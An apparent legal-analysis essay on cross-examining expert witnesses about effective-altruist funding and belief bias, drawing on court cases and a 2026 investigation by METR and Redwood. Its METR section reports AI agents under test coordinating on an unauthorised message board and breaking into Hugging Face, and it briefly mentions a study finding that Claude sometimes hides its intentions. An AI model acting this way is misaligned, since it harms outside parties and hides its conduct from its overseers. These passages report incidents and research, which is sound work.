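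Grants to AI researchers have grown quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists three 2026 grants from Coefficient in its *Funders*, totalling $26.1 million, including $22.7 million in October. FAR.AI, another research group, raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters were Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. Schmidt Sciences is not an EA organisation, and many researchers have both EA and non-EA funders.

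A lawyer can find much of this without a court order. Grant databases usually list each grant's recipient, amount and date, with a sentence about its purpose. American charities also file a yearly tax return, Form 990, but the public copy normally shows total contributions without the donors' names. Private foundations such as Good Ventures file a different form that lists their grants and investments, so it is often easier to start with the funder and trace its grants to the expert. The returns appear a year or more late, so they can miss a recent grant large enough to triple a laboratory's budget.

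Much more money may be coming once Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

### How "effective altruist" became an accusation

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Within days, critics were discussing who had spread his message. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that the researcher Parker Thayer traced the accounts that first shared it to groups with overlapping funders, including Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets part of its money from the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz and Tallinn had both invested in Anthropic. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called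 the affair a "psy op".

Officials also criticized effective altruism. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, quotes a Department of War post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a senior Pentagon official who called the movement's ideology "dangerous". According to Forlini, opponents of AI regulation were using the label to discredit concerns about AI before those concerns led to legislation.

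Other writers applied the argument to particular organisations and people. Bass (2026) wrote on X that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was "on Anthropic's payroll" because its funders' wealth depended on Anthropic's shares. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob*, the Foundation for Freedom Online (2026) objected to METR partly because its chief executive had favoured open borders. Wang (2026), writing in the Stanford Review, linked EA to an organiser of an open letter in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, citing the organiser's online forum account from 2015, a conference talk in 2016 and a job at a philanthropy.

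Ough reports that Moskovitz and Tallinn answered the criticism by saying they invested to help steer a company that presented itself as more careful than OpenAI. In its own defense, METR points to its funding rules, which bar donations from the staff of leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had meanwhile backed Coxon's warning with the words "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

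If Hubinger is sincere, the warnings are not just marketing, but sincerity doesn't help much against a charge of bias. Someone who expects a technology to kill everyone has a stronger reason to want a particular verdict than someone who is paid $500 an hour to testify that it will.

### Dependence on a philanthropy

The law on questions about dependence is the same as for developer grants. The lawyer may usually ask how much of the laboratory's budget the funder provides and when the grant comes up for renewal. Because there are so few philanthropies, they have a power that developers lack. A researcher who loses one developer's support can apply to its competitors or to a philanthropy, but a researcher who has offended Coefficient may find nobody else willing to fund the same work on the same scale. Developers, however, can cut off a laboratory's access to an unreleased model, which philanthropies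 cannot do.

A drug company plainly wants to hear that its drug works, but it is harder to show which findings a philanthropy wants. Open Philanthropy described its 2021 grants to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control, as supporting work "to reduce global catastrophic risks". A funder with that aim might welcome alarming results, since they attract attention and new laws. It also has a strong reason to want bad news about safety tests, because it should fear tests that give false reassurance. If Expert B's funder thinks this way, it would not want B to exaggerate how well the test works.

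The defence lawyer therefore needs more specific evidence than the funder's mission, such as a grant proposal in which the applicant promised to make the case for compulsory testing, or an email in which a programme officer complained about a reassuring paper.

### Membership and *United States v. Abel*

The leading American case on membership arose from the trial of John Abel for bank robbery. His accomplice, Kurt Ehle, agreed to testify against him. The defence called Robert Mills, who had been in prison with Ehle and said that Ehle had told him of a plan to implicate Abel falsely. The prosecutor then recalled Ehle, who testified that he, Mills and Abel all belonged to a secret prison gang whose members had to lie, cheat, steal and kill to protect one another. The trial judge allowed this testimony but kept the gang's name, the Aryan Brotherhood, from the jury.

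The Supreme Court unanimously approved. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that shared membership can show bias even without proof that the witness personally adopted the group's tenets. The gang's tenets were also relevant, because an oath to commit perjury for fellow members suggested how strong Mills's bias might be. Rehnquist added that if a group was loosely knit and had nothing to do with the subject of the case, as with the Book of the Month Club, the inference of bias might be small or nonexistent.

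EA falls somewhere between the gang and the book club. It is loosely organized and has no admission procedure, and the closest thing it has to an oath is a voluntary pledge to give away 10% of one's income. But part of the movement cares a great deal about how companies test AI models, which is related to the subject of B's testimony. A judge could reasonably allow a question or two about B's involvement.

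*Abel* is less helpful to the defence lawyer beyond that point. Mills belonged to the same gang as the defendant he testified for, but B does not share a movement with either party. The claimant is a company whose computers were damaged, and it may never have heard of EA. B's membership could show hostility to careless developers or a wish for stricter testing, but not loyalty to the claimant.

EA also has no tenet that requires members to lie. Critics sometimes argue that a movement that judges actions by their results must approve of useful lies, and they cite Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent EA donor whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023. When his company FTX collapsed, the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, said that it had long stressed honesty and ordinary moral limits on pursuing good ends. A sceptic could reply that MacAskill had an interest in saying so.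 Still, the lawyer would need proof of a duty to lie, and an argument about what a moral theory might imply is much weaker evidence than Ehle's testimony about the gang.

Wang's kind of evidence would be even weaker. An old forum account shows only that someone once wanted to read or join a discussion, and many people join EA discussions to disagree.

### Religion and unfair prejudice

Rule 610 bars evidence of a witness's religious beliefs or opinions when it is offered to attack or support the witness's credibility, so a lawyer cannot suggest that Catholics or atheists are less truthful than other people. According to the committee that drafted it, the rule still allows questions about interest or bias. For example, if a church is a party to the lawsuit, the other side may show that a witness belongs to it.

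EA describes itself as a philosophical and charitable project, so a judge would probably find that Rule 610 does not cover it. The rule's distinction between showing bias and disparaging a witness's beliefs is still useful. A lawyer who asks B about belonging to a movement that wants this test to be compulsory is asking about bias. If the lawyer instead brings up the movement's strange beliefs about the distant future, he is encouraging jurors to think less of B as a person, and the question deserves the same treatment as an attack on B's religious beliefs.

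The main protection for beliefs outside Rule 610 is Rule 403, which covers unfair prejudice and helped to keep Russell's opinion on catastrophe from the jury. The political attacks of 2026 made such prejudice more likely. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of EA's members were left-leaning. After the Pentagon's posts, some jurors may take "effective altruist" to mean a political opponent, and others may trust B more because they dislike B's critics, though neither reaction is relevant to the safety test.

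The trial judge's solution in *Abel* would work here too. The judge could let the defence lawyer establish that B belongs to a movement that prioritises catastrophic risk from AI and supports compulsory testing, but exclude the movement's name. Jurors would then know everything about the tie that bears on bias. The lawyer might object that jurors can't judge a movement without knowing its name, but the description would tell a juror who has never heard of EA more than the name would, and jurors who recognise the name may think of Bankman-Fried, open borders and much else.

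### Sincere belief

No rule excludes an expert for having a firm opinion about the subject. Experts are in court to give opinions. A cancer specialist who believes that smoking causes cancer is not biased against tobacco companies merely for believing it. If the belief came from the evidence, using it to discredit the expert's view of the evidence is circular.

An expert's beliefs are a better ground for attack when evidence no longer changes them. The defence lawyer could ask what result would have persuaded B that the test was unsound, or whether B has ever published a finding that made AI look safer. An expert who has warned about AI for ten years and never found a warning exaggerated would have difficulty answering. Opposing counsel could ask Expert A similar questions, since A may believe just as firmly that developers can be trusted to test their own products.

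Three awkward cases show why the charges have to stay separate.

A computer scientist might have a large Coefficient grant and think that talk of extinction is nonsense. The opposing lawyer can ask about the grant, since she may want it renewed. But calling her an effective altruist would be false, and the lawyer who called her could bring out on redirect what she has written against the movement. Her grant is also some evidence that Coefficient does not choose people only for their beliefs.

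The opposite case is an EA member without a grant. Suppose he works for a bank, testifies without pay, and has spent his evenings for years at meetings about AI risk. Questions about his income would not reveal a bias, but his friends may think less of him if his testimony helps a developer escape liability, and *Abel* supports asking about that. For a member who joined EA out of concern about malaria and has no interest in AI, the book club in Rehnquist's opinion is the closer comparison.

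The third expert published her views in 2019 and received her first EA grant in 2023, so the grant cannot have caused those views, but it may have made them harder to give up. Suppose a large study in 2025 cast doubt on her position. Before the grant, changing her mind would have caused her some embarrassment. Now her staff might lose their jobs if she did. The defence lawyer should focus less on the 2019 paper than on how she dealt with the 2025 study.

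### Whether a belief is a conflict of interest

Medical researchers have argued about a similar question for years. Journals require authors to declare financial interests, and some editors want them to declare strong beliefs too. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the study of passive-smoking reviews, and Quinn Grundy opposed declaring beliefs in this way in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016).

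Bero and Grundy argued that everybody has beliefs, experiences and intellectual commitments, so a rule that treated these as conflicts of interest would apply to everyone. A researcher can sell shares or refuse a grant but cannot give up a belief in the same way. Disclosure rules could also force people to reveal their religion or health, and could exclude those with direct experience of a problem. Bero and Grundy also worried that discussing non-financial conflicts distracts from financial ones, for which the evidence of harm is much stronger. They preferred to handle beliefs by putting people with different views on the same committee.

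Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth disagreed in *Dangers of Neglecting Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Health and Medicine* (2018). They saw no meaningful conceptual distinction between financial and non-financial conflicts, and pointed out that the two kinds of interest are often entangled. The same year, John Ioannidis and John Trepanowski suggested in *Disclosures in Nutrition Research* that nutrition scientists should disclose their advocacy and dietary preferences. Under their proposal, a committed vegan who studies the health effects of meat would have to disclose being vegan.

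Bero and Grundy's argument only partly applies in court. It gives a good reason not to exclude B, because if belief disqualified experts, nobody who had thought hard about AI could testify. But a cross-examiner isn't trying to exclude B. Trials already handle beliefs roughly as Bero and Grundy recommended, by letting two people with different views speak. Their concern about privacy also applies, and Rules 610 and 403 partly address it.

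Wiersma and colleagues have the stronger argument about entanglement, at least in AI safety. When a philanthropy funds B's institute because of a shared fear of catastrophe, it ties B's income to B's opinion. Nobody can sensibly divide that relationship into a financial part that counts and a non-financial part that doesn't.

### How allegiance affects results

Trials of psychotherapy provide the best evidence that researchers' beliefs alone can be associated with different results. Researchers in that field have often practised, taught or even invented one of the therapies they compare. They call a preference for one therapy "researcher allegiance", and the tendency of trials to favour the preferred therapy the "allegiance effect".

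Lester Luborsky and colleagues examined 29 comparisons of therapies in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances* (1999). They measured the researchers' allegiance from their writings, their colleagues' ratings and their own ratings of themselves. Combined, these measures had a correlation of 0.85 with the results. Thomas Munder and colleagues pooled 30 meta-analyses in *Researcher Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research* (2013) and found a smaller average correlation of about 0.26. In a simple case where half the researchers prefer each therapy and half the trials favour each, a correlation of 0.26 means that the preferred therapy wins about 63% of the time, while a correlation of 0.85 means that it wins over 92% of the time.

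Munder and colleagues also found that the size of the effect varied with the reviewers' own allegiance to the idea that allegiance causes bias, which suggests that research on allegiance bias is subject to the same bias.

The correlation does not prove that belief distorts results. Yan Leykin and Robert DeRubeis argued in *Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research* (2009) that a researcher may prefer a therapy because earlier trials showed that it works, in which case the preference reflects the evidence rather than distorting it. A researcher who prefers a therapy may also deliver it more skilfully or train the therapists better, which would make a trial unfair even if nobody misreported anything.

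Expert B is less exposed to this problem than a therapist, because company records can confirm most of what B says. Allegiance could still affect B's judgment about which tests were similar enough to count. Allegiance should worry jurors more if B also says the test would have prevented the break-in, because that opinion depends on many choices that nobody else can easily check.

### METR and Redwood after the Hugging Face break-in

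The same witness can face attacks over both developers' money and EA money. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in three outside investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was working under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

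METR is funded by donations. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* gives its 2024 revenue as $13.6 million, with 99.7% from contributions and none from payment for services. The donors METR names on its website include the Audacious Project (a funding scheme at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also thanks pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy, and donors acting on recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures is on the list, although METR adds that there are "many others". Bass's claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll through Good Ventures therefore looks wrong, or at least unproven. The link through Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund is real but concerns one donor among many.

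Redwood has had much closer ties to Coefficient. Open Philanthropy gave it $9.42 million in 2021 and recommended another $10.7 million over 18 months in 2022. Together these grants equal 57% of the $35.3 million in contributions that Redwood reported from 2021 to 2023, according to the tax returns in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on Redwood's board until November 2023. Cotra, who worked for Open Philanthropy at the time, was a director until August 2024.

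Tax records are published with a delay, so they can mislead about an organization's current funding. Stan reports that Redwood now runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Its 2024 return lists just $9,659 in contributions and $2.9 million in spending, so a lawyer who read only that return might conclude that Redwood no longer had a funder.

Neither organisation took payment from OpenAI for the investigation, but they used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models, equal to about 5% of METR's spending in 2024. METR has long relied on such gifts. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that thieves stole one of METR's access keys and used up $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given it. METR's policy on cash donations has become stricter. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder once wrote that some employees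 of AI companies could donate if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. METR now refuses all such donations.

Redwood's ties to developers are different. According to Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, it advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and it worked with Anthropic on a study which found that Anthropic's model Claude sometimes hides its intentions. Redwood also earned $343,734 from services in 2023, and a cross-examiner would want to know who the customers were.

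Suppose one of the investigators testifies for a business suing OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer would bring up the EA grants, the investigators' fear of losing control of AI, and Redwood's work for Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. In another case, OpenAI might call the same investigator to show that it had been open about the incident. The claimant's lawyer would then ask about the free credits, the invitation to OpenAI's offices, and the hope of being invited back.

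The second cross-examination would draw mostly on the investigators' own report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from it, and limited direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the private version had over a hundred. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and state on the cover that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report says so.

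An opponent could make that footnote sound like a confession. But most experts under the same pressure would not have written it, and the report was fairly critical of OpenAI. The investigation's agreed scope is a more serious limit. Greenblatt (2026), in a post also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, which is nearly the whole question in a negligence case. An investigator could describe the agents' behaviour honestly and still leave the jury knowing very little about whether OpenAI had been careless.

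The two attacks could both be valid, even though one implies that the investigators were too soft on OpenAI and the other that they were too harsh. A wish to keep access might have affected which subjects they agreed not to examine, while their fears about AI might have affected how they interpreted the agents' behaviour. Jurors would have to consider the scope and the interpretation separately, and could check at least part of the interpretation against the agents' own messages.

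### What the funders' shares are worth

Bass puts Good Ventures' holding in Anthropic at more than $7.7 billion, the majority of its portfolio, up from $500 million early in 2025. Partisan posts repeat such figures freely, so before putting them to a witness, a lawyer should check them against the foundation's tax return, which should show what it held at the end of the tax year. Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since listed its shares, so anyone who knows how many the foundation holds can now work out their value. Chen guesses that Moskovitz and Tallinn both have a lot of their wealth in AI, but adds that the same may be true of much of the economy.

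Even a філanthropy's huge holding in an AI company has a limited effect on the experts it funds. If a philanthropy had $12 billion, half of it in Anthropic shares, a verdict that cut the share price by 4% would cost it $240 million, or 2% of its assets. If it then reduced every grant in proportion, an institute receiving $5 million a year would lose $100,000. A lawyer could reasonably ask an expert about that loss, but it is a much weaker motive than the chance of losing the entire grant by annoying the person who renews it.

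Chen asks how exposed the field would be if the leading developers lost about 80% of their value. In such a crash, the hypothetical philanthropy would lose 40% of its assets, and the institute would lose $2 million a year. But one expert's opinion about one safety test is very unlikely to cause a crash like that.

The lawyer also has to explain which verdict the expert would want because of the shares. If OpenAI loses a negligence case, Anthropic's shares might rise because customers switch to it, or they might equally fall because investors expect that every AI developer will soon be sued. Critics of the funding network believe that alarm about AI helps Anthropic in either case, because it leads to regulation that only large companies can afford. This may be true, but the theory predicts general warnings about AI much better than it predicts criticism of Anthropic's own models, such as Redwood's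 finding about Claude.

### Cross-examining Expert B

Suppose that the philanthropy behind B's institute owns shares in one of the defendant's competitors. Before trial, the judge ruled that the lawyers could describe the philanthropy's priorities but could not use the words "effective altruist" or "doomer". The defence lawyer has B's report and the institute's grant application, and B has to answer yes to each of these questions:

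- "One philanthropy pays $4 million of your institute's $5 million budget?"
- "It owns shares in a company that competes with my client?"
- "To get that money, your institute promised to 'build the case' for compulsory testing?"
- "You told this jury that three developers were running the test before the break-in?"
- "One of those three used a version in which the agent had no way to break into anything?"

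The lawyer then asks whether B has attended conferences that Sam Bankman-Fried paid for. The claimant's lawyer objects under Rule 403. The judge sustains the objection because B never dealt with Bankman-Fried and because a fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange is irrelevant to how developers test agents.

On redirect, the claimant's lawyer first asks about the grant. B says that the institute first recommended the test three years before receiving it. In its application, the institute also promised to publish any evidence that a test did not work, and last year it published a paper that led two developers to abandon a different test. When asked about the competitor, B says that it had not run the disputed test either, and that the report lists it among the companies that should have.

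That answer greatly weakens the question about shares, because B's report harmed the company the philanthropy had invested in. The claimant's lawyer still has to deal with the looser version of the test. B concedes that that version should not count, but says that the other two developers ran the full test, and that one published dated results and the other's engineer has already testified. The defence can now argue to the jury that only two developers were running the full test, which is too few to make it an industry standard.

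## How courts have weighed research paid for by supporters of a cause

No court seems to have decided yet how much EA-linked funding should count against an expert's evidence. The closest rulings come from lawsuits over marriage, biology lessons, medical care for transgender minors and guns, where people with strong beliefs had paid for research or looked for witnesses. A judge decided each case without a jury and published reasons, so readers can separate what the judge thought of the expert's backers from what the judge thought of the work.

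### The Regnerus study

In *DeBoer v. Snyder* (2014), April DeBoer and Jayne Rowse, who were raising three adopted children, challenged Michigan's ban on same-sex marriage in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The state argued that children do best with a married mother and father, and its first expert was the sociologist Mark Regnerus. Judge Bernard Friedman found his testimony "entirely unbelievable and not worthy of serious consideration".

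Regnerus had surveyed 15,000 people aged 18 to 39. Of these, 248 reported that a parent had been in a same-sex romantic relationship while they were growing up. He compared them with people whose biological parents had stayed together. The 248 were more likely to have been arrested, whether the parent was their mother or their father. Those whose mothers had been in such a relationship were also more likely to be unemployed.

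Friedman first addressed the study's funding. In 2011, a funder had told Regnerus's side that it was confident the study would vindicate "the traditional understanding of marriage", and that "time is of the essence". Friedman noted that court rulings were threatening that understanding at the time. He did not believe Regnerus's testimony that the funding had not affected his impartiality, and wrote, "The funder clearly wanted a certain result, and Regnerus obliged."

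He then turned to the method. Regnerus had set out to study people "raised in" different kinds of family, but he included anyone whose parent had had a same-sex relationship of any length. Of the 175 people whose mothers had had one, 90 had never lived with their mother and her partner at the same time. Only two had lived with both throughout childhood, and Regnerus described those two as comparatively well adjusted. Most of the others had seen their parents' relationship fail, which by definition had not happened to anyone in the comparison group, so the study could not separate the effect of a parent's sexuality from the effect of a break-up.

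Michigan would almost certainly have lost without the finding about the funder. Friedman also gave no significant weight to the state's three other experts on child outcomes, and made no finding about who had paid for their research. One of them, the economist Douglas Allen, found in Canadian census data that 72% of young people living with married heterosexual parents had finished high school, compared with 60% of those living with gay fathers and 52% with lesbian mothers. On cross-examination he conceded that the gap was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for the parents' education, their marital status and five years of residential stability. When Friedman explained why the state's argument about children failed, he discussed the flaws in Regnerus's and Allen's studies and did not mention the funder again.

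The finding about the funder turned a criticism of the study into an accusation of dishonesty, for which the evidence is weaker. The funder's statements prove that it hoped for a particular result and was in a hurry, but Friedman cited nothing to show that it had helped choose the definition that ruined the study. The definition suited the funder so well that suspicion is reasonable, but a researcher working too fast might have chosen it honestly. Regnerus had also admitted in his expert report that poor outcomes "may not be due to the sexual orientation of the parent", which someone determined to please a sponsor would be unlikely to concede.

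The plaintiffs' lawyers had elicited evidence that supported Friedman's finding. Pride Source, a regional news outlet, reports that Regnerus admitted on cross-examination that the Witherspoon Institute, a conservative organisation, had funded the study, and puts the total from Witherspoon and other conservative groups at roughly $700,000. In the trial transcript, *Bench Trial* (2014), Regnerus also confirms that he wrote an article in December 2012 about pornography and support for same-sex marriage, and a lawyer asks whether Witherspoon ran the online publication that carried it. Because he wrote the article after the study came out, it is better evidence of a continuing relationship than of influence on the survey.

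The Sixth Circuit reversed Friedman's judgment in November 2014, and the Supreme Court reversed the Sixth Circuit in June 2015 in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. Both courts decided the constitutional question without revisiting what Friedman had said about Regnerus.

### Intelligent design in Dover

In 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, required teachers to tell biology students about intelligent design, the claim that some features of living things are too complex to have evolved without a designer. A group of parents sued, arguing that this promoted religion. In *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005), Judge John Jones agreed with them after a trial of about six weeks.

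Two of the board's scientific experts, the biochemist Michael Behe and the microbiologist Scott Minnich, were fellows of the Discovery Institute, the main organisation promoting intelligent design. Jones quoted the institute's internal strategy paper, the Wedge Document, which aimed to replace materialist explanations of nature with a theistic understanding. A funder's mission is usually weak evidence against an expert, but it mattered more here because the Constitution forbids public schools to promote religion, and Jones had to decide whether intelligent design was religious. The movement's aims would have been relevant to that question even if neither scientist had belonged to it.

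Jones considered separately whether intelligent design was science. He held that it relied on supernatural causes, that it treated any gap in evolutionary theory as proof of design, and that scientists had refuted its criticisms of evolution. Behe had written that science would never explain how the immune system evolved. The parents' lawyer showed him 58 peer-reviewed publications and several books on the subject, and Behe replied that they were not good enough. The exchange damaged Behe's credibility, although it included no questions about his institute.

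The court would therefore have concluded that intelligent design is not science even without the evidence about the movement. Its ruling that Dover had violated the Constitution, however, depended heavily on religious purpose.

Jones also heard the other side attack an expert's beliefs, and he gave the attack little weight. The parents called Barbara Forrest, a philosopher who had written a critical history of the intelligent-design movement. The board's lawyers tried to exclude her, and at trial they questioned her about her ties to secular humanist groups and the American Civil Liberties Union, whose lawyers were helping the parents. Forrest was plainly not neutral, but Jones relied on her at length. Her most important evidence was a set of drafts of the textbook that Dover recommended to its students, which anyone could compare, whatever they thought of her. After the Supreme Court ruled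 against teaching creationism in 1987, the editors had replaced "creation" with "intelligent design" throughout the book.

No appeals court reviewed the case, because Dover's voters had replaced most of the school board shortly before the ruling and the new members did not appeal.

### Experts recruited by an advocacy group

Regnerus testified again in *Brandt v. Rutledge*, a challenge to an Arkansas law that barred doctors from providing puberty blockers, hormones or surgery for gender transition to anyone under 18. In his 2023 findings, published on FindLaw, Judge James Moody wrote that the Alliance Defending Freedom, a Christian legal group, had recruited three of the state's four experts at a meeting in Arizona held to find witnesses who would defend such laws. The three were Regnerus, the plastic surgeon Patrick Lappert and the endocrinologist Paul Hruz.

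Moody saw "nothing nefarious about an organization recruiting witnesses to testify for their cause". But he said it was clear from listening to the three men that they were testifying more from religious doctrine than as *Daubert* requires of experts. He gave no example of doctrine in that passage, and his remark comes close to the use of religious belief that Rule 610 forbids.

The judge's other reasons were enough to disregard two of the three witnesses, even without knowing how they came to be in court. Regnerus had no training in medicine or mental health. Lappert had never performed surgery for gender transition and accepted that he was not an expert in treating gender dysphoria, the distress that such care is meant to relieve.

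Hruz is a harder case. He had never treated a patient for gender dysphoria either, but he regularly prescribed the same drugs to children with other conditions and so knew their side effects. Moody called him unqualified, like the others, but also answered his arguments. He found the research on these treatments about as good as the research behind many other treatments for minors, and he noted that the risks Hruz described had not stopped Hruz from giving the drugs to his own patients. These answers suggest that Hruz would have failed to persuade Moody anyway, though if the finding about religion affected how Moody treated any of the experts, it was probably Hruz.

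Moody treated the state's fourth expert, Stephen Levine, quite differently. He considered Levine, a psychiatrist who had co-founded a gender clinic in 1974, "a very credible witness" who struggled with a conflict between his faith and his scientific understanding. Levine did not support the ban and thought that cutting off current patients would be "devastating". Moody thought Levine was sincere but rejected his opinion that there was too little evidence that the treatments worked.

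Regnerus had himself alleged bias at the trial, testifying that all the major medical associations supported this care because of ideology, not science. Moody found no evidence for that and gave his testimony no weight. A brief in the litigation published by the State of Tennessee made a similar charge under the heading "Biased Advocates, Not Neutral Experts". The people behind that brief could fairly complain about unequal treatment, since Moody himself concluded that the opinions of Regnerus, Lappert and Hruz were "grounded in ideology rather than science". Moody had more evidence than Regnerus did, because he knew about the meeting in Arizona and had watched the men testify. But recruitment does not prove that a doctor's opinion comes from ideology, as Moody had more or less acknowledged.

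The plaintiffs' experts had commitments too. Dan Karasic, a psychiatrist, had co-written the professional standards of care he was defending. Moody counted this as part of his expertise, along with more than 30 years of treating patients with gender dysphoria. Gonzalez Rogers treated Stuart Russell's work for an AI safety association in much the same way. Judges seem less troubled by an expert's commitment to a subject when the expert also has long practical experience of it.

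In *Brandt v. Griffin* (August 2025), the Eighth Circuit reversed Moody's decision. Judge Duane Benton, writing for eight of the ten judges, followed a Supreme Court ruling on a similar Tennessee law. He held that the Arkansas law distinguished between patients by age and medical procedure, not by sex or transgender status, so it needed only a rational basis. A law can pass that test even if the state's experts make a poor impression at trial, so the reversal does not show that Moody misjudged them. But a lawyer who quotes his findings now has to acknowledge that the judgment was reversed.

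### Advocacy data in gun cases

Gun research has wealthy supporters on both sides. Michael Bloomberg, who founded the gun-control group Everytown, has given large sums to the Johns Hopkins school that houses a leading centre for gun policy research, and gun-rights groups pay for their own experts and studies. In *Duncan v. Becerra*, a challenge to California's ban on magazines that hold more than ten rounds, each side had data from its own allies used against it.

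California's expert Lucy Allen, an economist, used stories collected by the National Rifle Association (NRA), whose state affiliate was among the challengers, to calculate that people fire an average of about 2.2 shots in self-defence. The NRA publishes such stories to show that guns save lives, so it had no reason to choose ones that made large magazines look unnecessary. Judge Roger Benitez still rejected the figure, because a set of selected news stories is not a representative sample. He objected to the method, and his objection would have applied equally if a university had collected the stories.

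California had also submitted a mass-shooting survey by Mayors Against Illegal Guns, a gun-control group that later became part of Everytown. In a 2017 ruling, Benitez went through the shootings in the survey and concluded that the ban would have made little difference in most of them. He could use the group's data against the ban because the survey listed the shootings individually.

Benitez struck down the ban in 2019. A larger panel of the Ninth Circuit reversed him in 2021, relying on the figure of 2.2 shots that he had rejected. After the Supreme Court changed the legal test for gun laws, Benitez struck down the ban again in 2023, and the Ninth Circuit again upheld the ban in March 2025. The judges disagreed about how much Allen's figure proved, but neither court decided the argument because of the NRA's politics.

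### The climate chapter in the judges' manual

In 2026 opponents made similar attacks outside any trial, against the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a book that judges themselves consult. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency, publishes it jointly with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The fourth edition appeared in December 2025 with new chapters on subjects including artificial intelligence and climate science. Jessica Wentz, an environmental lawyer, and Radley Horton, a climate scientist, wrote the climate chapter. Both had ties to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law at Columbia University.

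Twenty-seven Republican state attorneys general demanded on January 29 that the judicial center withdraw the chapter. Eight days later the center's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, replied in one sentence that the center had omitted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026).

Twenty-one attorneys general then asked the National Academies to remove it too, in the Montana Department of Justice's *Letter to National Academy of Sciences re Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2026). Most of their case against the chapter concerned people:

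- **The authors.** Wentz had argued in a court brief against an Alaskan oil project that the world must phase out fossil fuels as rapidly as possible. Horton had taught judges at events run by the Climate Judiciary Project, an advocacy group in the eyes of its critics.
- **People the authors thanked for feedback.** Michael Burger represents Honolulu in its suit against energy companies and has a position at Sher Edling, the law firm leading most such suits. Michael Gerrard had written that litigation was needed until voters elected leaders who would act on the climate.
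- **Scientists the chapter cited.** At least three had given expert evidence in support of climate litigants the year before. One of those cited was Naomi Oreskes, who had also asked for the glyphosate review's retraction.

The attorneys general also argued that the chapter presented disputed methods as settled and left out contrary views. This objection to the chapter's contents is a stronger kind of argument, but they gave it much less space in the letter than they gave the list of ties.

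Wentz and Horton responded in Columbia Law School's *Defending the Climate Science Reference Guide*. They wrote that scientists, judges and staff from both publishers had reviewed the chapter, and that it discussed at length how confident scientists were about different findings. The earlier letter to the judicial center had objected to the statement that humans have "unequivocally warmed the climate", among others. Wentz and Horton replied that the scientific support for this was overwhelming, and that suppressing science because it was inconvenient to some litigants would be unethical. In June, twenty-three other attorneys general, along with New York, Chicago and a Texas county, protested against the removal and blamed "unfounded partisan pressure", according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Letter to Federal Judicial Center* (2026).

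In Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges* (2026), two legal experts defended the choice of Wentz and Horton as authors. Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, saw "no difference" between their affiliation and that of a medical author who belonged to a health law institute. David Faigman, a law school dean, said the manual should have balanced authors but need not present every viewpoint, just as a chapter on the measles vaccine need not include its opponents.

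Gertner and Faigman answer the complaint about affiliation well, but later evidence about Burger made a different complaint more serious. In October, Roger Pielke Jr., a critic of the chapter, described emails that the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee had obtained. According to Pielke (2026), in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*, the National Academies had invited Burger to write the chapter and base it on an article he had published in 2020 with Wentz and Horton. Burger disclosed his work for cities suing fuel companies. In March 2023 the judicial center told him that the committee overseeing the manual thought it "inadvisable" for him to be an author. He agreed to step aside but kept helping with the drafting "behind the scenes", as he put it. Pielke also calculated that more than 40% of the text on attributing extreme weather to climate change was copied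 or lightly reworded from the 2020 article.

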